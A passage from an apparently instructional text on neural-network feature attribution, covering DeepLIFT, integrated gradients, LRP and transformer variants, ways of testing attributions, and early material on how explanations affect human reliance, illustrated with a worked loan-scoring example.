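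The trees are a student model, so users need to check how closely they match the language model on altered prompts left out of the trees' training. Both methods also share the problem of artificial inputs, since a prompt with half its words missing is unlike most text a language model was trained on. Deleting a word can have a different effect from replacing it with a blank, so users should report which they did.

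## Tracing a prediction through a neural network with DeepLIFT

LIME and KernelSHAP run a model repeatedly on altered inputs. With access to the inside of a neural network, it is faster to start at the output and work backwards through the layers. Training already does this to calculate gradients, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every input. DeepLIFT (deep learning important features) makes a similar pass, but compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed it for cases in which gradients miss important inputs.

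### Where gradients fail

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The loan rule needs only one. If M (missed payment), D (high debt) and J (job under a year) are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is

$50 - 40\,\text{ReLU}(1 - M - D) + 20J$

We call this network A. If someone has neither a missed payment nor high debt, the ReLU returns 1, which subtracts 40 points. If they have either problem, the ReLU returns 0 and subtracts nothing.

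The refused applicant has all three features, so the ReLU's input is −1 and its output is 0. If M were slightly smaller, the input might be −0.9, and the output would still be 0. The gradients with respect to M and D are therefore both 0. Only J has a nonzero gradient, of 20 points. An explanation based on gradients would attribute the whole score to the applicant's new job, which never changes a decision. This problem is called saturation. The missed payment and the debt have already had their full effect, so small changes to them don't change the score.

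Gradients can also jump. Suppose a unit calculates ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, its output and gradient are both 0. At x = 10.1, its output is only 0.1, but its gradient is 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to assign credit, gives x a credit of 10.1 at x = 10.1, whereas DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives it 0.1.

### How DeepLIFT passes credit backwards

The user chooses a baseline, which DeepLIFT papers call the reference, and runs both the reference and the actual input through the network. Every unit then has two values, and the gap between them is its difference from reference, written Δ. The credits $C$ of the inputs $x_i$ must add up to the difference in the output $t$:

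$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the summation-to-delta property. To satisfy it across many layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is an input's credit divided by its difference from reference:

$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \dfrac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$

It resembles a gradient, except that it measures the slope over the whole step from the reference to the actual input. Multipliers also combine across layers as gradients do. For an input $x$, units $y_j$ in the next layer and an output $z$, the chain rule is

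$m_{\Delta x \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}$

Two rules supply the individual multipliers. Under the Linear rule, the multiplier of an input to a weighted sum is its weight. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier of a ReLU, or of any other unit with one input, is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. (When the change in the input is close to zero, the gradient takes the place of this ratio.)

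For the loan applicant, take someone with none of the three features as the reference:

| Part of network A | Reference | Applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − M − D | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| ReLU(1 − M − D) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score | 10 | 70 | 60 |

The ReLU's multiplier is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5. M's weight into the ReLU is −1, and the ReLU's weight into the score is −40, so M gets −1 × 0.5 × −40 = 20 points. D gets 20 in the same way, and J gets 20 directly. The total is 60, as it should be.

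For a network that outputs a probability, it is better to explain the number just before the final step. Suppose the final step is a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its input is $x_1 + x_2$. If the reference is 0 for both, the reference probability is 0.5. When $x_1$ is 100 and $x_2$ is 0, the probability is almost 1 and $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.5. When both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but $x_1$ shares the increase with $x_2$ and gets only 0.25, even though it contributes 100 to the sum in both cases.

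### Inputs that cancel each other out

The Rescale rule can give a score of zero to an input that matters. A network can compute min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, as a − ReLU(a − b). With a = 5, b = 3 and a reference of 0 for both, the ReLU takes in 2 and returns 2, so its multiplier is 1. The input a gets 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. All the credit for the output of 3 goes to b, even though the output would be 0 if a were 0.

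The RevealCancel rule handles positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. It averages the effect of each when it comes first and when it comes second. For a unit $f$ with reference input $x^0$, the positive part gets

$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$

and the negative part gets the same with the signs swapped.

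| Contribution to the ReLU | Effect if first | Effect if second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 from a | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| −3 from b | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

Now a gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and b gets 1.5 as well. These are also the Shapley values.

Whether this answer is better depends on the question. Raising a from 5 to 6 would change nothing, which is one reason to give all the credit to b. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the same function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and consider the choice "somewhat subjective". RevealCancel can also pick up noise. If a unit has a threshold that keeps out weak signals, the positive part of the input may cross it alone when the full input does not, and the rule then gives credit to signals the unit never passed on. RevealCancel makes no difference in the loan network, because M and D push the ReLU in the same direction.

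### Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a different remedy for saturation, called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$

For the loan applicant, M and D rise together from 0 to 1. The ReLU is active for the first half, so M has a gradient of 40 there and 0 for the rest, which averages to 20. The credits always add up to the full difference in the output. In practice the software computes a gradient at each of 20 to 300 steps along the line, so DeepLIFT is usually much faster.

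Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts with the output itself. At each layer it divides that amount among the inputs in proportion to what each one added to the weighted sum. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, proved that for networks of ReLUs the basic form of LRP is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input. Basic LRP would therefore give M and D scores of zero.

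*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) showed how closely DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are related. With the Rescale rule, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient of each ReLU or similar unit with the unit's average slope between the reference and the input, while integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network. The two methods can give different results, but they agreed closely in most of the paper's tests on images and film reviews.

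The tests removed a random group of features from an input and compared the change in the output with the group's total credit. The team tried 100 groups of each size and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. Removing one feature at a time was best at finding the few most important features, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for larger groups. The researchers also proved that none of these methods can be right for groups of every size unless the model behaves like a weighted sum. For example, the loan applicant's credits of 20 points each for M and D match the change from removing both, but not the change from removing either one alone.

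### The original experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. Each method they compared gave every pixel a credit for "8" and a credit for "3", and they erased the pixels with the largest gap in favour of "8", up to 20% of the image. They then measured how far the network's output had shifted from "8" towards "3", using about 1,000 images of the original digit.

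DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved it furthest. Integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network. The test therefore supports RevealCancel but provides little evidence about how well DeepLIFT handles saturation, the problem it was meant to solve.

The second test used simulated DNA. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA at short patterns of letters, known as motifs. The team generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. The team trained one network with separate outputs for detecting GATA1, TAL1 and the presence of both. A good method should credit a TAL1 motif when explaining the output for TAL1 or for both, and ignore it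 when explaining the output for GATA1.

In sequences with both motifs, the gradient method, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif no credit for the "both" prediction, which RevealCancel never did. The best results came from using Rescale in the early layers, which detect motifs, and RevealCancel in the later layer that combines them. This task should favour RevealCancel, since detecting both motifs is much like calculating min(a, b).

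### Choosing the reference, and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT gives no credit to an input that equals its reference. If the reference is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even if the network recognises pandas by their black ears. Black was a sensible reference for the digit images because their background is black. For DNA, the researchers used the average frequency of each letter, or several shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep its letters but break up its motifs.

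DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside KernelSHAP, combines DeepLIFT's multipliers with Shapley values. It usually averages the credits over many references from background data. Suppose the references are the 1,000 past loan applicants. For the 750 with neither a missed payment nor high debt, M and D get 20 points each. For the other 250, the ReLU already outputs 0 in the reference, so M and D get nothing. M and D therefore average 15 points each, and J averages 14 because 70% of the references have held their job for over a year. These averages match the SHAP values in the previous section, but only because of how network A combines M and D.

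### Networks that give the same answers

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can explain the same behaviour in two different ways. They argue for implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same attributions. One of their examples is the pair

$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$

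$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$

The two networks always give the same output, which is 1 when $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. With a reference of 0 and the Rescale rule, DeepLIFT assigns $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in $f$, but 2 and −1 in $g$. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Training could produce either network by chance.

Integrated gradients has a similar weakness when the inputs are yes/no features. Suppose another lender's network, B, uses ReLU(1 − M − 2D) instead. B gives every possible applicant the same score as network A does.

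| Method | M, D and J in network A | M, D and J in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 20 |
| DeepLIFT, reference with no features | 20, 20, 20 | 13.3, 26.7, 20 |
| Integrated gradients, same baseline | 20, 20, 20 | 13.3, 26.7, 20 |
| DeepSHAP, all past applicants | 15, 15, 14 | 10, 20, 14 |
| Exact Shapley values, baseline with no features | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

Strictly speaking, integrated gradients does not break the requirement here, because the networks differ on fractional inputs. With D = 0.5 and no other features, network A gives 30 and network B gives 50. No applicant has half of a yes/no feature, but integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, which passes through such points. Shapley values are calculated with each feature fully on or off, so they are the same for both networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of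 the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

If an applicant had been told that the debt counted twice as much as the missed payment, that difference would have reflected how the network happened to be trained. Exact Shapley values avoid this problem and are quick to calculate for a table with a few yes/no features. The problem matters less to a researcher who wants to know how one particular network reaches its answer, since network B does give debt a larger weight.

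### Finding the DNA patterns that a model uses

Genomics researchers still use DeepLIFT regularly. Cells leave some stretches of DNA open, where transcription factors can reach them, and biologists want to know which motifs keep a stretch open. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier network, BPNet, to predict how open a 1,000-letter stretch is from the 2,114 letters in and around it. Trying every single-letter change to one sequence would take 6,342 runs of the network. DeepLIFT scores all the letters in one backward pass per reference, and another program, TF-MoDISco, groups the high-scoring stretches into motifs.

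These scores exposed a fault while the team was developing ChromBPNet. The network predicted both the total signal from a stretch of DNA and how the signal varied from letter to letter. DeepLIFT highlighted known motifs for both predictions, but for the variation it also highlighted many letters that matched no known motif. These letters matched the sequences that Tn5, the enzyme that cuts the DNA in the laboratory test, tends to cut. The network's predictions were accurate partly because it had learned this cutting bias. The team then trained a small second network on closed stretches of DNA, where the bias is nearly all there is to learn, and used it to separate the effect of the bias from that of the motifs.

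Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*. They trained 945 ChromBPNet models, five for each of 189 cell types, on measurements of 817,740 fetal cells. DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco produced a list of 508 motifs, of which 493 make DNA more open and the rest less open. In one stretch of DNA that is active in the precursors of red blood cells, the scores highlighted two GATA motifs, which fits GATA1's known role in making these cells. Thirty-eight motifs resembled nothing in existing databases. The scores are a reason to test those motifs experimentally, but they only describe what the models learned, which could include another quirk of the measurements.

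Cancer researchers have also used ChromBPNet scores. *A Plastic EMP1+ to LGR5+ Cell State Conversion as a Bypass* compares the scores in colorectal tumour samples with and without a drug, and searches the top 10% of DNA letters for motifs.

### Propagation rules for transformers

DeepLIFT has trouble with networks that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues use the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and a reference of 0, the output is 4, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each input 4, for a total of 8. The 2016 version had suggested dividing the joint effect of two factors equally, which would give each input 2 here.

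Transformers, the networks behind large language models, do this kind of multiplication in every attention layer, where they combine information from different words. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to these layers with the same equal division. It also adds a rule for layers that rescale activations to a standard size. A straight-line approximation of such a layer can lose 99% of the credit to a constant term, so AttnLRP passes the credit through unchanged.

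To compare methods, the team replaced the words of a text one after another, once starting with the highest credit and once with the lowest, and measured the gap between the two effects on the model's output. A larger gap is better. These are the results for LLaMA 2, a language model with seven billion parameters:

| Method | Classifying film reviews | Predicting the next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
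| Random credits | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

KernelSHAP was too slow to include. On an image model small enough to run both methods, KernelSHAP scored 4.71 and AttnLRP scored 6.19. AttnLRP needs about two forward passes and one backward pass however long the text is, while methods that remove words need at least one run per word.

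Since the credit passes back through every unit, AttnLRP can also show which units mattered. When a small language model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the units with the most credit responded to text about cold. The researchers switched it off and strengthened a unit for sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the candy store.

Relevance patching applies the same idea to the search for important components. The usual test, activation patching, replaces one component's output with its output for a different prompt and measures the effect on the answer. This is reliable but needs a separate run for each component. A faster method estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced those gradients with LRP's coefficients, at the same cost. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model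 had to work out who received an object, and checked how well each estimate correlated with real patching. For the blocks between attention layers, the results included:

| Model | Gradient estimate | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.471 | 0.622 |

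The improvement for GPT-2 is large, but relevance patching did worst on the largest of the eight models, and current models are far larger. Gains were generally smaller for the attention layers, and in GPT-2 Small the gradient estimate was slightly better for these layers (0.979 against 0.962). The team used no special rule for attention, so adding one like AttnLRP's might help.

Writing rules for each new type of network takes work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces that work by attaching rules to the basic operations that software already records to calculate gradients. Other researchers use the credits to change a model as well as explain it. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates credits for a model's parameters and uses them to guide further training. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference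 Time* (2026) uses credits while a model is answering, to make it less likely to describe things that are not in a picture.

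## Testing an attribution before relying on it

The methods described so far have given the missed payment (M) anywhere from 0 to 20 points for the same applicant and loan model. The loan rule is short enough that we can see where each number comes from. For a large network, nobody knows the right answer, so people who rely on an attribution have to check it indirectly. Each of the following checks catches some faults and misses others.

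### Repeating the run and changing the baseline

The easiest check is to run the method again with the same settings. If the ranking of features changes, part of it is noise, and the usual remedy is to use more perturbations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number until the attributions stopped changing noticeably. They settled on 3,000 perturbations for LIME on tables of credit and court records, and 500 on news articles. KernelSHAP needed only 128 for the court records, because they have seven features and 128 perturbations cover every possible subset, so no random sampling is needed.

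If two runs agree, the noise is small, but the attribution can still be misleading. For example, LIME with a badly chosen kernel width gives the same poor explanation every time.

The next test is to recompute the attribution with several reasonable baselines, which shows how much the ranking of features depends on that choice. A ranking that changes is not necessarily wrong, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret it. In the refused applicant's SHAP values, for example, the short time in the job (J) went from first place to no credit when the baseline changed.

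### Planting a feature that matters

A lender could copy its records, add a made-up column for the colour of the application form, and mark everyone with a blue form as refused. It would train a copy of the model on these records, then switch the colour for a few applicants to confirm that the copy's output depends on it. For an applicant with a blue form and no other problem, a good attribution should rank colour as the most important feature.

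If the colour is missing from the top of the list, the method has failed an easy case and nobody should trust it on a harder one. Finding the colour shows that the method can detect a single strong feature, but not whether it can handle cases like M and high debt (D), where either feature is enough by itself.

The captions that Kim and colleagues wrote into photographs to test TCAV were planted features of this kind. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports weaker results for TCAV on skin-cancer classifiers with known target concepts. A target counted as recovered only if it had the highest average TCAV score, and differed significantly from random directions, in at least six of eight settings. TCAV recovered fewer targets than the paper's main method, which edits the images. The researchers also trained one classifier on shuffled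 labels, where a good method should find nothing, but this control did not distinguish between the methods.

Other benchmarks use models simple enough for researchers to work out the correct attribution once they have defined "correct". *XAI-Units* (2025) calculates the correct attribution relative to a baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it by changing parts of the input and recording the effect on the prediction. If only one feature is changed at a time, the correct attribution for the refused applicant is 0 for M, 0 for D and 20 for J. Exact Shapley values of 20 each would then be marked wrong, even though they were calculated correctly. A benchmark result is therefore useful only to someone who wants attributions to measure the same thing the benchmark does.

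*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, found that no attribution method was best in all conditions. It recommends that software show users how accurate each method is, rather than choose one for them by convention.

### Deleting and inserting features in order

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the one with the most credit, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early, so a low average is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so a high average is better. Papers usually report the area under the curve, which is much the same as the average.

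For the refused applicant, swapping M and D makes no difference, which leaves three orders to compare:

| Order | Scores after each deletion | Average | Scores after each insertion | Average | Deletions before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, J | 70, 30, 10 | 36.7 | 50, 50, 70 | 56.7 | 2 |
| J, M, D | 50, 50, 10 | 36.7 | 30, 70, 70 | 56.7 | 3 |
| M, J, D | 70, 50, 10 | 43.3 | 50, 70, 70 | 63.3 | 3 |

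The deletion test gives the first two rankings the same score, even though one puts J last and the other first. Removing J causes a small drop immediately, while removing M and D causes a larger drop one step later, and the averages are equal. The third ranking scores best on the insertion test but worst on the deletion test.

Many researchers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion result from the insertion result, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026) do. Here the difference is 20 for every order, so the combined measure cannot rank them.

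The removal orders do differ in how soon they change the decision. Removing M and D first gets the applicant approved after two steps, while the other orders take three. An explanation of a decision should therefore be tested on the decision itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* mentions one such measure, the minimal deletion set, which is the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

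A ranking of features should at least beat a random one. Poché and colleagues check this for the methods in their Interpreto library, which has two tests of attributions, insertion and deletion. For the loan applicant, random orders have an average deletion score of 38.9, and the best ranking beats that by only 2.2 points. With so few features, a user would learn more from the individual scores.

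Deleting something also means choosing what replaces it, so the baseline matters again. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice can strongly affect which attribution method wins. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, which makes it harder for a method to win through one lucky choice. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their eight versions of Shapley values, the zero baseline scored 0.11 on a deletion test where lower is better and the mean baseline scored 0.19, but no version was best on every measure. (Such measures also turned out to be poor predictors of whether explanations help people, which the next section covers.)

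Both tests use only the order of the features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this penalises methods that spread credit over many words, because a little noise can swap words with similar credit. The paper's own method had this problem and came second on deletion with one language model and third with another, so its authors had a reason to look for faults in the test. Their criticism still has merit, because swapping two words with credits of 0.101 and 0.100 hardly changes an explanation, but the test treats it like any other swap.

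### Removing features and retraining

A model may also fail on altered inputs because it has never seen anything like them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

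The ROAR (remove and retrain) test calculates attributions for every training and test photograph, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains new networks from scratch, five for each setting. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels were probably informative. If it does not, either those pixels did not matter or other pixels contain the same information.

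They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the test began removing the informative ones.

On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU) did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of each photograph, did far better than random. The study did not include LIME, SHAP or DeepLIFT. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested DeepSHAP with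 ROAR on small photographs, and accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

These results may partly reflect the shape of the regions each method removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attributions before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems.

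They also removed 90% of each image in a set of bird photographs without using attributions. Retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 5.3% when they formed a single random rectangle. ROAR therefore gives better scores to methods that remove solid patches. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, which could partly explain their success. A fairer control would be to remove random patches about as solid as the ones the method picks.

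When the data is a table, the lender could drop columns and retrain the model on its past decisions. Without J, the new model would still get all 1,000 decisions right. It would get 950 right without M, and 750 without both M and D. These results show what a model could learn from the remaining columns, which may differ from what the original model uses. If the records included Z, the probation column that always equals J, dropping J would not make even a model retrained on the scores less accurate, because it could use Z instead.

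### Randomising the model

An attribution that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculating the attributions at each stage.

| Method | Attribution after randomising |
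|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changes clearly |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Looks similar, but the ranking with signs no longer matches |

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still looked plausible.

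One test of an attribution method is to compare its pictures for a trained network and a random one. If they are the same, the method can't show what the trained network learned. The pictures from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

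Users should compare the attribution values as well as the pictures. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the values had changed completely. The same warning applies to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, which gives the same result as gradient × input in a ReLU network with no constant terms and a reference of zero.

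An attribution method can also fail the test because of the images used. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, even a random network's attribution may outline the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these. The test is therefore best run on pictures that contain something the network should ignore.

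### Comparing methods

Another check is to explain the same prediction with several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

The researchers turned these habits into six measures of agreement. One is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

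$\text{feature agreement} = \dfrac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$

Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. The remaining two compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. One uses a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

LIME, with a weight of 1/3, gave the refused applicant 10 points for M, 10 for D and 20 for J. SHAP, with approved applicants as the baseline, gave 20, 20 and 14. The two explanations agree on the order of only one of the three pairs of features, M and D, which tie in both. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is a reason to look at the settings and decide which question the applicant is asking.

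The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The methods tended to disagree more on data with more features and on more complex models.

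To see how people settle such conflicts, the team showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network trained on court records. In 68% of the responses, people said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. KernelSHAP was the favourite, chosen in 66.7% of disagreements where it was an option, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. People gave three main reasons for their choices:

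- One method had a better theory or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit tables (23%).

Fourteen of the participants had encountered this problem in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The often-quoted figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or had no answer therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

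Judging an attribution by intuition is risky, because someone who prefers explanations that make sense to them may reject one that reveals a fault in the model.

Attribution methods can also agree and still be wrong. Gradient × input and integrated gradients usually agreed, but they are closely related and can share the same errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that different methods agree more about them. This may make the explanations easier to use, but the agreement then comes partly from the training, so it is weaker evidence that the explanations are right. A developer can also build a model so that perturbation-based explanations of it mislead people.

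### A limit on complete and linear methods

Many users prefer SHAP and integrated gradients because both have proven mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of these properties do not help answer some of the questions people most often ask.

A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, as SHAP's do. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the credit it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, and the paper does not discuss DeepLIFT.

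Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves slightly from its current value. The output might rise, fall or stay the same. The theorem says that for any two such behaviours, and any rule that tries to tell them apart using only the attribution,

$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$

Specificity is the chance that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that it recognises the second, each for the model where the rule does worst. No rule can guarantee better results than flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

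The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values and that the baseline includes some outside the small range. It also assumes that the possible models include some, such as neural networks, whose outputs can vary freely outside that range. The theorem does not cover the loan model's yes/no features.

To see why it holds, take two models that score applicants only on their debt, with zero debt as the baseline:

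| Debt (thousands) | Score from the first model | Score from the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 9 | 46 | 52 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

Both models' scores rise from 10 at the baseline to 50 for an applicant who owes 10,000, so every complete method attributes 40 points to the debt in each model. But paying off 1,000 would lower the score by 4 in the first model and raise it by 2 in the second. The 40 points measure the change from a distant baseline, not the effect of the small change the applicant is asking about.

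This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues used eight datasets, with ten networks for each, to test whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

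The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and concerns what a user can infer from them about small changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes crediting groups of features instead of individual ones, much like treating M and D as a single player in SHAP.

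### Asking the model directly

Running the model on slightly altered copies of an input directly shows how small changes affect its output. Bilodeau and colleagues did this to find the correct answers for their experiments, using 20 altered copies of each input for each feature.

They also proved that direct testing can work for any model whose output cannot change too steeply. Suppose the feature can move by up to $\delta$, the smallest change in output that matters is $\varepsilon$, and the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature. With $n$ random runs, the test never reports a change when there is none, and its chance of detecting a real one is at least

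$1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features can change together, and for ten features a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. A user can avoid most of these runs by narrowing the question first.

Running the model twice would confirm, without any attribution, that removing the refused applicant's missed payment changes the decision only if the high debt is also removed. There are only eight possible inputs, so the lender could check them all.

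## Measuring the effect on trust and decisions

An attribution can describe the model accurately and still not help the person who reads it. A loan officer might misread it, ignore it, or find it so convincing that they stop checking the model's recommendations. Only studies of people can show which of these happens, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

### Trust, reliance and decision quality

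Studies of explanations measure at least five outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | What people say they think of the system | Ratings of statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
| Reliance | How far people act on the system's output | How often they choose its answer or change their own to match |
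| Appropriate reliance | Following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong | The same counts, taken separately for right and wrong outputs |
| Decision quality | How good the final decisions are | Share of correct decisions, sometimes also speed |
| Adoption | Whether people use the system in their work | Usage records |

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with the help of a model whose recommendations are right for 80 of them.

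| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right recommendation | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Follows a wrong recommendation | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Follows the model in total | 72 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The explanations increased the officer's reliance on the model but didn't improve the decisions, because the officer accepted twice as many wrong recommendations with them. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Accepting every recommendation would have given 80 correct decisions, more than the officer made in either column.

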